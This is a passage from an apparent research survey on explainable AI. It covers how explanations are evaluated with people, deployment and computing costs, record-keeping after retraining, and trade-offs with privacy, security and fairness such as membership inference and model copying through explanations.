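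Evaluations towards the top of the table take more effort and money, and most researchers seem to use those at the bottom. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* searched 18,254 papers and found only 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned testing with people. Of those, 128 reported such a test, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since a paper could include a user study without using any of the search terms in its title or abstract. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated with users.

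The 128 tests also varied in quality. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

A fair test compares people who get a model's advice with people who get the same advice and an explanation. Comparing people who get both with people who get no help would credit the explanation with the effect of the advice.

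The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people given advice with explanations did better on average than people without support, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises, found no significant difference between explained and unexplained advice.

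Fluent explanations from language models don't seem to help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People followed the advice more often, but their reliance on wrong advice rose at least as much as their reliance on right advice. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

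Explanations can make people accept more of a model's advice without improving their decisions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model is right about 80% of loan applications. Without explanations, loan officers follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They decide correctly when they follow right advice or overrule wrong advice, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. With explanations, they follow 85% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 74%. But the share of advice they accept has risen from 74% to 82%, so a lender who measured only acceptance would think the explanations were working. The officers would have been right 80% of the time if they had always followed the model.

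One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that found this tendency. In it, when the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong.

Explanations do help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation helped people spot deceptive texts. In the other, explanations did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the reanalysis finds that they contained hardly any useful information people didn't already have. Whether an explanation adds useful information seems a better guide than the average effect, because it suggests when to expect a benefit.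 A loan officer gains little from reading that late payments count against an applicant, but might gain from learning that the model treated a disputed payment as late.

Explanations may also help people decide when to leave a task to the model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts earned rewards for making predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Explaining the AI's overall logic to some of the experts beforehand led them to judge their own ability more accurately and to delegate more often and more effectively.

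Short experiments may miss benefits that take time to appear. A loan officer eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted and can learn which explanations to distrust. Participants in an experiment can't learn this unless someone tells them how well they did. A meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), included ten studies that gave such feedback, but several of them didn't test explanations.

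### Trust can fall when understanding rises

Many evaluations ask whether people trust a system more after reading an explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* shows why this measure can mislead. The study used a loan model trained on census data in which 31% of men but only 11% of women would qualify. The model was more likely to recommend loans to men, and it gave different decisions to one pair of applicants who differed only in sex. Each participant saw the decisions in one of six displays, which the researchers had adjusted to show the same feature scores as far as possible.

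People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The statistical analysis suggests this was because they were more likely to notice the bias. Follow-up experiments support that account. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, and rose by a smaller amount when they left the model unfair but redesigned the display so that people noticed the bias less.

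Lower trust was therefore a sign that the explanations worked. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding, as the correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. Asking users whether an explanation is clear therefore cannot replace asking them questions about the model.

### Setting a pass mark

Dembinsky and colleagues found that few tests of explanations come with a threshold for what counts as good enough. They advise using several tests and comparing the scores with those of naive or random explanations. The lender could require, for instance, that deleting features in the explanation's order lowers the model's score faster than deleting them in a random order in 95% of cases, though it would have to choose the 95% figure itself because no theory supplies one.

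Counterfactuals can be held to a stricter standard because the lender can check them. Before telling an applicant that a clean payment record would have led to approval, the lender can run the altered application through the model. It is reasonable to require every counterfactual to pass this check. Feature scores don't specify what a change would do, and given Bilodeau and colleagues' results, a builder shouldn't promise that they predict it.

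For explanations meant to improve decisions, *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines their value as the average accuracy with them minus the average accuracy without them. It recommends first running a pilot without explanations to find out what people don't already know. If loan officers already know everything the explanation would contain, no version of it will meet the lender's target for improvement. The lender should also limit how often officers follow wrong advice, since this can increase without lowering overall accuracy.

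The target must also be one that the trial is large enough to test. If explanations raised accuracy from 74% to 77%, the lender would need about 3,200 decisions with explanations and another 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. A trial with a handful of experts cannot show that an explanation meets such a target, though it may show that the explanation confuses them.

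Any such mark can serve as an acceptance criterion if the requirement specifies the model, the users and the task. After retraining, the lender has to repeat at least the automatic tests, because a new model with the same accuracy may rely on different features.

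## What makes explanations hard to run in a working system?

An explanation method can pass every test and still go unused, because somebody has to run it on live cases, quickly enough for people who are busy with other work. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) report what was, to their knowledge, the first study of how organisations handle this. They interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools yet, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations had used such tools.

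Most of the explanations went to engineers who wanted to debug a model they had built. Of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, five served engineers, three served domain experts such as loan officers, and none served the people affected by the decisions. Feature scores were the most common type of explanation, and nobody reported deploying a global method. Organisations said they did not show explanations to outsiders because the explanations often contradicted what experts believed, some took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could leak private data.

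### Who uses explanations now, and why projects stall

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners to each describe a recent project that used an explanation method. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques among them. When asked why they chose their method, 18 mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only 10 that it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into a workflow. Even so, 26 said explanations had helped moderately or significantly, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

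Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found less satisfaction among 15 language-processing specialists, most of them from industry. Eleven said current methods did not meet their goals. Practical complaints included heavy use of computing power and memory, delays that made real-time use difficult, and unmaintained software libraries. Several also found the usual methods infeasible for large language models.

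News organisations seem to have hardly started using explanations. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. No organisation explicitly reported using an explainability algorithm, although one interviewee thought the engineers "probably use everything". Several debugged their recommendation systems by picking a few users and checking the results by hand. Those who liked the idea of explanations had put them off because improving the recommendations came first, the data infrastructure wasn't ready or they had no time. Others doubted that readers cared. One said that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. This is weak evidence that readers don't care, since those who don't know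 that an algorithm chose their articles are unlikely to ask about it.

Explanations are harder to postpone in finance than in news recommendation, where a system can run for years without them and more urgent tasks keep taking priority. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked 20 finance professionals to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and one consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval. Cost and speed then limited what was feasible.

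All these studies used small samples recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how many companies use explanations.

### Computing time

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The paper introduces the system as deployed at a European bank, but its limitations section describes it as a representative profile rather than a specific real system. The running times are also typical figures for each method, not measurements.

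The model has 250 boosted trees, each up to six splits deep, and uses 87 features. It scores about 4.2 million payments a day. For each payment, the system has 200 milliseconds to calculate the features, score the payment and explain the score.

Calculating Shapley values directly from their definition requires the model's output for every subset of the features. With 87 features there are 2<sup>87</sup> subsets, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. At a billion subsets per second, one explanation would take about five billion years.

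A version of SHAP made for trees avoids nearly all of this work. The model's score is a sum over its trees, so the program can calculate Shapley values for each tree and add them up. Within a tree, a payment reaches an endpoint, or *leaf*, after at most six questions. At most six features therefore affect whether it gets there, and the program can ignore the other 81 for that leaf. That leaves 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 subsets per leaf instead of 2<sup>87</sup>. The algorithm also processes these subsets together as it moves down the branches, so its work grows with

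trees × leaves × depth² = 250 × 64 × 6² = 576,000 steps at most.

This figure describes how the work grows and isn't an exact count of operations, but a modern processor can do that much simple arithmetic in milliseconds. Doubling the number of trees doubles the limit, while doubling the depth to 12 multiplies it by 256, because each tree could then have 4,096 leaves. The shortcut works only for trees, so if the bank switched to a neural network, it would have to go back to approximations such as Kernel SHAP with a sample of the subsets.

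| Method | Typical time per payment | Use that Mestre and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for trees | Under 50 ms | Every payment |
| Prototypes (similar past payments) | About 60 ms | Analysts' review screens |
| LIME | About 80 ms | Users, when counterfactuals are too slow |
| Counterfactuals | About 100 ms | Disputed payments and analysts' reviews |
| Surrogate tree for the whole model | Too slow for live use | Weekly audit documents |

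Explaining every payment seems unnecessary. About 0.08% of the 4.2 million daily payments are fraudulent, or 3,360. The model catches 83% of these, and 71% of its alarms are correct, so it raises about 3,900 alarms a day, about 1,100 of them on honest customers. At 50 milliseconds per explanation, explaining every payment takes 58 hours of processor time a day, while explaining only the alarms takes about three minutes. Engineers also need feature scores for ordinary payments to monitor the model, but a sample would be enough.

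Counterfactuals for disputes don't have to be computed within the 200 milliseconds either, because a customer can only dispute a payment after the bank has blocked it. How fast an explanation has to be depends on who is waiting for it. During development, one of Evite and colleagues' interviewees was happy to start a job in the evening and collect the results in the morning, but another said that nobody would use a finished tool that took an hour. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations in production, which have to be computable at scale, from those used to learn about the data during research, which have to be robust and consistent.

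### Correlated features

The fraud model counts a customer's payments and totals their spending over the last hour, day and week. Using a stolen card five times in ten minutes raises all six numbers at once.

Suppose these six features raise the fraud score by a total of 0.30, with SHAP giving each of them 0.05, and a foreign merchant adds 0.10. The foreign merchant then tops the list, and an analyst may conclude that the customer is travelling. If the bank adds up the six related scores before displaying them, the burst of spending comes first with 0.30. Grouping features like this is easy and probably worth doing. However, if the grouped features interact with other features, their sum can differ from the Shapley value the group would get as a single feature.

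When features are correlated, a counterfactual can also describe an impossible case. If a customer has spent £500 in the last hour, a search might lower the day's total to £300 without changing the hour's total, which is impossible because the day includes that hour. Mestre and colleagues give the example of a payment that would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant had been in the customer's home country. But a smaller payment would also lower the spending totals, if these include the current payment. To get a correct answer, the program has to change the payment itself, recalculate every feature that depends on it and score it again for each change it considers, which slows the search. Bhatt and colleagues found that many existing techniques instead used crude approximations or returned the closest training example with a different outcome. Such an example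 is a possible case, but it may differ from the customer's payment in many ways.

### When the model is retrained

A new model can change the explanations without changing any decisions. The lender could replace its formula with the points sheet that makes the same decisions. The sheet gives 1 point for a high income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a clean payment record. Under the old formula, the refused applicant fell short of the ideal applicant by 0.2 for debt and 0.3 for late payments, so debt accounted for 40% of the shortfall. On the points sheet, the shortfall is 1 for debt and 2 for late payments, so debt accounts for a third. An applicant who got both explanations might think the lender had changed its policy.

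Counterfactuals can become false in a more harmful way. The lender told the refused applicant that a clean payment record would have been enough. Suppose the applicant spends a year improving the record while the lender raises the pass mark from 0.65 to 0.75. The applicant now scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7 and is refused again. The original explanation was correct for the model then in use, but the applicant reasonably treated it as advice. The lender should therefore either say how long the statement holds or honour it for a fixed period.

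In fraud detection, models go out of date quickly because criminals change their methods once the bank starts catching them. Mestre and colleagues point out that old feature scores then become unreliable, and that their own framework doesn't measure how stable explanations are over time. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study could already measure how much each feature was drifting. It also wanted to know which drifting features had a large effect on the model, since a feature the model hardly uses can drift without much harm.

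Average feature scores can change because of new customer behaviour, a new model or a new reference. Engineers can isolate the model's effect by running the old and new models on the same stored cases with the same reference.

### Reconstructing a past decision

Suppose the applicant complains eight months after the refusal, when the lender has retrained its model twice. Running the current model on the applicant's current data would explain a decision that nobody made. To explain the original one, the lender needs to have kept

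- the input values exactly as the model received them
- the version of the model and of the code that calculates its features
- the pass mark and any rules applied after scoring
- the settings of the explanation method, such as the reference for Shapley values or the random seed for LIME
- any change that an employee made to the result
- the explanation that the applicant received.

If a bank corrects a late payment record in March, a calculation in April will no longer give the input value that the model used in January. Input values are easy to overlook because the lender may think it can recalculate them.

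Storage is a minor expense in the fraud case. Saving 87 numbers of 8 bytes each for every one of the 4.2 million daily payments takes about 2.9 gigabytes a day, or roughly a terabyte a year. The model has at most 250 × 127 = 31,750 questions and leaves, so the bank can easily keep every version. With these records, the bank can compute most explanations on request instead of in advance, although keeping so much payment data creates privacy risks.

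The harder part is getting someone to record the right information before anyone complains. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the most prominent problem for models in production was a lack of the metrics, logs and user feedback needed to reproduce and correct errors. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) that these systems fail by making wrong decisions, not by crashing. Missing records can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

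### Different interfaces for different people

One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees had built a credit model that used signals such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business team could not understand its SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. The interviewee therefore built what the paper calls a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the features' effects into linear, inverse and complex. These categories showed the team, much as a coefficient would, whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. A SHAP value for one customer can't show this, so the translator has to look at many customers.

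Another interviewee used language models to put Shapley values into words. This saves work, but the extra step can introduce errors, and a third interviewee stressed that constant manual checks are needed. A bank could reduce the risk by having a program insert the numbers and feature names into fixed sentences, and using a language model only where fixed sentences are too rigid.

Even people in the same department may need different interfaces. In the fraud case, an analyst needs detailed evidence to decide whether to overrule the model, while a customer service agent needs a short reason suitable for a customer. Mestre and colleagues combine both groups into one "user" score and acknowledge that this hides the difference. In Evite and colleagues' study, the consultant who certifies AI systems based the level of detail on how far back in the process someone had to look. The end user might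 read only that the balance was too low, while a developer or auditor tracing the decision back would get more technical information at each step.

Three of the news organisations had built internal dashboards, partly to show editors what the recommendation system was doing. One data scientist said such tools were very helpful for spotting inappropriate pairings of articles. Editors at that organisation had objected, for instance, when the system linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. A convenient view of the results was enough for them to see the problem without feature scores.

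For *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), Chazette, Klünder and colleagues asked 19 practitioners from seven companies how they would develop an explainable self-driving car. All 19 recommended a user-centred process. Because the car was hypothetical, they described what they considered sensible rather than what they do under a deadline.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

All of these problems get worse when several organisations contribute to a decision. Suppose the lender buys a credit score from a supplier and refuses anyone below 600. If an applicant scores 580, the lender can truthfully explain that the score was too low, but the applicant wants to know why it was 580, and only the supplier has the model and perhaps the data. According to Piernot, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

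The lender could try a model-agnostic method, but the supplier would have to accept altered applications and might charge for each one. If each request cost a penny, for example, checking a single counterfactual would cost a penny, but running LIME with 5,000 variants would cost £50 per refusal. The supplier may also have updated its model since the refusal, so the lender could be paying to explain the wrong version.

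This kind of dependence is common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, uses self-reported data from about 100 firms. Wraight's article on the survey, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), reports that firms get about half of their most important AI systems from outside. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

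A supplier's general assurance can't explain why one applicant scored 580. The lender has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can ask for a version number with every score, notice of updates, access to old versions and the main reasons for each low score. If the supplier refuses, the lender knows before it turns down its first applicant that it won't be able to explain that part of its decisions.

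## How do explanations affect privacy, security and fairness?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues conclude that builders must address interpretability together with data privacy, model confidentiality, fairness and accountability. In the case of the supplier that won't explain a credit score of 580, an explanation could expose unfair treatment of the applicant, but it could also reveal whose records were used to train the model or help a competitor copy it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues didn't measure these effects. Other researchers have measured several, and the results depend heavily on the kind of explanation and the model.

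### How feature scores reveal who was in the training data

In a *membership inference attack*, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This matters when membership itself is sensitive. For example, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data for a model of loan defaults knows that the person has borrowed money.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, explain how feature scores can give this away. Training tends to push a neural network's decision boundary, where approval turns into refusal, away from the records in the training data. The output hardly changes near those records, so their gradients are small. An applicant who is new to the network is more likely to be close to the boundary, where gradients are large. The attacker therefore calculates how much the feature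 scores φ<sub>i</sub> vary around their average φ̄,

Var(φ) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (φ<sub>i</sub> − φ̄)²

and guesses "member" if the result is below some threshold. Scores of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 give 0.0006, while scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2 give 0.14, so with a threshold of 0.05 the attacker would call only the first person a member.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on six datasets. Half of the records they tested were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

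| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| US census incomes | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

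The attack succeeded only on models that were *overfitted*, meaning they did much better on their training records than on new ones. Overfitting alone was not enough, because gradients vary so much between images that the signal disappears. The number of features also mattered. On artificial data, gradients had almost no connection with membership up to about 100 features, and the connection was clearest between 1,000 and 10,000. A lender whose model uses thirty features and does equally well on new applicants is therefore at less risk. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better attack might succeed.

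The leak also depends on what else the lender publishes. When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with the model's probabilities and its error on each record, the attack did no better than with the most revealing of the three alone. Adding gradients may leak little more information if the lender already publishes exact scores, but could create a new leak if it publishes only "approved" or "refused".

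LIME and SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage, which Shokri and colleagues consider a weakness of the two methods. Both test the model on altered inputs unlike its training data, so they can fail to reveal that the model has memorised its training records.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) report much larger leaks, including from images. They tested 15 explanation methods at their default settings on three image datasets and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had. They measured leakage as the share of members an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand, so guessing would score 0.1%. In the standard set-up, however, the seven methods they list scored between 0.07% and 0.52%. The attack became strong only when they trained it on non-members from a different source. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising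 where a picture came from, and an attacker facing a real lender might not be able to rely on that.

They also tried simple defences, such as capping extreme feature scores, setting small ones to zero and adding noise. These reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and lowered usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. But they measured usefulness by stability, so the result doesn't show that the protected explanations still described the model accurately.

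### Explanations that display training records

An explanation based on influence functions leaks more directly, because it consists of training records. The lender might explain a refusal by showing the five past loans that affected it most. A past borrower's record often has a large influence on the model's output for that borrower, so someone who submits the borrower's details may get the record back.

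Shokri and colleagues tested this with simple models trained on about 2,000 records each. When they displayed the five most influential records, 21% of the people in the census data and 63% of the diabetes patients appeared in their own explanations. Only training records can appear, so an attacker doesn't have to guess whether those people were in the training data. They also recovered almost all of the training data when it had many features, by choosing further queries carefully.

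Small groups were often more exposed than others, though not always.

| Group | Share of the data | Appeared when one record was shown | Appeared when five were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diabetes patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| African American patients | 19% | 36% | 66% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
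| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The figures for children are rough because each training set included about four child patients. The pattern probably arises because a model generalises poorly about unusual people and memorises them instead. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data had a high income, so the model could predict their incomes without memorising anyone.

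### What privacy noise does to explanations

The standard protection against membership attacks is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person, a randomised training procedure M has to satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results. With ε = 0.1, adding one person can make no result more than about 11% likelier. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. For neural networks, engineers usually achieve this by capping each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise.

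Anything computed from the private model alone has the same guarantee, so many explanations need no further protection. SHAP needs it when its reference is an average over the training records, because it then uses those records again. An explanation that displays training records cannot meet the guarantee for any value of ε. If a borrower's record has a 10% chance of appearing when it is in the data and no chance when it isn't, the formula would require 0.1 ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · 0, which is false for every ε.

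The noise added to protect privacy usually changes explanations, sometimes completely. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020), the features' influence looked random at ε = 0.5 and became more meaningful as the researchers relaxed the privacy guarantee to 2 and then 10. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of private and non-private models were largely uncorrelated. For language tasks, *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) found that privacy made explanations worse in most cases but improved them in some. Strict privacy did comparatively little damage to explanations for news articles, perhaps because a few words can identify a topic, whereas the evidence of a reviewer's opinion is spread over many.

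A different explanation isn't necessarily a worse one, though. The private model may really rely on different features, as two equally accurate non-private models can. A fair test would compare how much explanations differ between a private and a non-private model with how much they differ between two non-private models.

*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. The researchers trained random forests on four datasets (census incomes, credit card defaults, reoffending and student dropout) with ε between 0.001 and 1. They explained each prediction with a list of conditions, such as "no missed payment last month". To compare a private explanation with a non-private one, they divided the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If two lists contain three different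 features in total and share one of them, they score 1/3.

The overlap was between 0.39 and 0.87 for forests of 10 trees, and between 0.88 and 1 for forests of 1,000. It hardly changed with ε. If noise were the main cause of the differences, the overlap should have risen as the noise fell. The more likely cause is that this kind of forest chooses the features in its trees at random, with or without privacy. Large forests also have longer explanations, which raises the overlap because two lists that include most of the features are bound to share many of them. Strict privacy made the forests less accurate, and the explanations classified fewer cases correctly at ε = 0.001 and 0.01.

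The privacy gain was small in this experiment. Three of the four non-private forests already resisted the membership attack, which Allana and colleagues ran on the models rather than the explanations. Their method picks trees partly by accuracy on the training records, so the formal guarantee doesn't seem to cover the explanations, although the paper says it does.

A builder can also leave the model unchanged and add noise to the explanation. The refused applicant's Shapley values, measured against the ideal applicant, are −0.2 for debt and −0.3 for late payments. If the lender adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, debt will look more important than late payments in about 24% of explanations. *HXAI* (2026), a study of smart electricity grids, reports that noise on centrally computed SHAP values often changed the ranking of features and reversed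 signs, while a design that calculated explanations locally and then combined them preserved the ranking and the signs. The noise also differs each time, so an applicant who asks twice gets two different explanations. Someone who asked a hundred times could average the answers and remove most of the protection, so the lender has to store its first answer or limit the requests.

*SoK* (2023), a review of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes counterfactuals that cross a noisy model's decision boundary without changing the real outcome. Suppose the lender decides with its original formula but calculates explanations from a noisy copy, in which low debt adds 0.2 instead of 0.1. According to the copy, the refused applicant would pass with a score of 0.7 after paying off the debt. The original formula would give 0.6, so the lender would refuse the loan again. The lender can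 avoid this error by calculating explanations from the formula it uses to make decisions.

### What an explanation reveals about the person it concerns

Private training protects the people in the training data but not the applicant whose decision needs explaining. Shapley values of 0, −0.2 and −0.3 are measured against the ideal applicant, and anyone who knows that reference can infer that this applicant has a high income, heavy debts and some late payments. Ben Hmida and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed people's data from Shapley values on leading commercial machine-learning platforms. They also cite work that inferred race and sex from explanations. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that nobody yet knew how private training affects such inferences.

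The explanation reveals nothing new to the applicant, who already knows these facts. The risk comes from other readers, such as a call-centre worker, a supplier that puts the scores into words, or anyone with access to the explanations the lender keeps for complaints.

### Copying a model through its explanations

Outsiders can copy a model by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. Counterfactuals speed this up because each one identifies a point close to the decision boundary. Suppose a lender's decision depends on a salary threshold between £0 and £100,000. An outsider who sees only approvals and refusals can halve the range with each application, and needs 17 applications to find the threshold to the nearest pound. One counterfactual, "you would have been approved with £45,000", gives the same information.

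Gradients can reveal even more about a model at once. A linear model with 30 features has 31 parameters, one weight per feature and a constant. An outsider who sees exact scores needs 31 well-chosen applications to work them out, but a single gradient contains all 30 weights, and one score then gives the constant. A deep network is harder to copy because each gradient describes the model only near the case it was computed for.

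These figures were calculated for very simple models. For a real model, the saving depends on its complexity and on how exact the explanations are. Shokri and colleagues cite studies in which researchers rebuilt models from gradients and from counterfactuals. They add that copying is unavoidable as long as people can query a model, but that leaking training data is more likely an undesired side effect of current methods. Explanations therefore affect how many queries someone needs to copy a lender's model more than whether they can copy it.

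A lender that wants to keep its model secret can't publish a complete global explanation, since anyone could use it to reproduce every decision. The lender could still show one to an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential.

### Finding weaknesses and exposing them

Engineers use explanations to find faults that attackers could exploit. An engineer who learns from LIME that the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting" can retrain it before anyone fools it by adding the word. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that interpretability in general can help in this way by drawing attention to small changes that would alter a model's output. They give the example of a stop sign that vehicles misclassified as a 45 mph limit sign after a change too slight for people to notice.

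The same knowledge helps an attacker. In the fraud example, the counterfactual about a payment below £120 in the customer's home country shows an honest customer why the bank blocked the payment, but it also shows a thief how to spend the rest of the money. Giving feature scores to the bank's own analysts is much less risky, so the security of an explanation depends largely on who receives it.

Attackers can also target explanations. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews research in which tiny changes to an input greatly altered the explanation without changing the prediction. Such an explanation could mislead an analyst who relies on it, even though the model's prediction is right. The usual defence against manipulated inputs is to train the model on them. With images, this often makes a network's internal features easier for people to interpret, but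 with other kinds of data it can reduce the fidelity of explanations.

### Finding bias and hiding it

A lender can measure unfair outcomes without any explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list three criteria for comparing groups:

- *Independence*: the model approves the same share of each group.
- *Separation*: the model approves the same share of good borrowers in each group, and the same share of bad ones.
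- *Sufficiency*: approved applicants are equally likely to repay in each group.

The criteria can conflict. If 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people. It satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence, because it approves 80% of the men and 50% of the women. Explanation methods cannot remove this conflict or establish which criterion should take priority.

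Explanations can help when the lender wants to know why the groups differ. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still use a postcode that largely reveals it, and feature scores can show how much the model relies on the postcode. The law school counterfactuals that changed students' race revealed the same kind of problem more directly. But a deployer can present explanations that make a biased model look fair, so an explanation the deployer selected is weak evidence of fairness.

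Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Cresswell cites a study by Dai and colleagues that found this is quite common when post-hoc methods explain neural networks. An average can hide the difference. If 90% of applicants belong to a majority group, and a surrogate agrees with the model for 97% of them but for only 77% of everyone else, its overall agreement is still 95%. People in the smaller group would get a wrong account of their decision almost eight times as often as people in the majority. A lender can check for this by measuring fidelity separately for each group.

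Privacy protection can add to the disadvantage. A network usually fits small groups badly at first, so their records have large effects on each training step. Differential privacy caps these effects, so the network learns less from the records it fits worst. The small groups whose records are most likely to appear in explanations may therefore also lose the most accuracy when a lender uses differential privacy.

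### Does explainability support the other properties or conflict with them?

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, argue that explainability is the foundation of every other part of responsible AI, including fairness, robustness, accountability, privacy and safety. The evidence supports them on fairness and robustness, because explanations can reveal that a model relies on proxies for race or on words like "Posting", which accuracy figures miss. It doesn't support them on privacy, where they claim only that builders can *combine* explanations with techniques that protect privacy. That makes explainability compatible with privacy, but not a foundation for it. A better argument would be that influence functions can show an engineer which people a model has memorised, which helps privacy as long as only the engineer sees the explanation.

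In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that trade-offs arise because each property requires a model to ignore different changes. Privacy requires the model to give nearly the same results when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as sex changes, and robustness requires it when the model's environment changes. Explainability requires the model to ignore irrelevant changes but respond to relevant ones in a way people can follow.

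This account works well for influence functions. An explanation that names the most influential past loan has to change when that loan leaves the data, but protecting privacy means the change can't be noticeable. The account gives much less reason to expect a conflict between privacy and explanations that relate inputs to outputs. A loan formula that the lender wrote by hand would be fully explainable and have no training data to leak. Fairness and explainability don't require opposite things either, since a model can ignore sex and an explanation can show that it does. Binkyte and colleagues mostly work through pairs in which one property conflicts with accuracy or usefulness, so their detailed cases aren't direct evidence that explainability conflicts with privacy or fairness.

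They propose modeling causes, so that a system can ignore some influences and keep others. They cite work in which causal models resisted membership attacks better and needed less noise. However, the lender would first have to know what causes what, and Wachter and colleagues doubted that accurate causal models were practical.

Cresswell found harmful interactions in both directions between every pair of five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. The review deliberately covers only harms, so it shows that conflicts are possible but not that they outweigh the benefits. Cresswell also asks theorists to prove more results about which properties cannot be achieved together. The table shows which conflicts follow from definitions and which depend on a builder's choices.

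| Conflict | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying training records and differential privacy | Mathematical | A record can appear only if it was in the data |
| A complete global explanation and a secret model | Mathematical | The explanation is enough to reproduce every decision |
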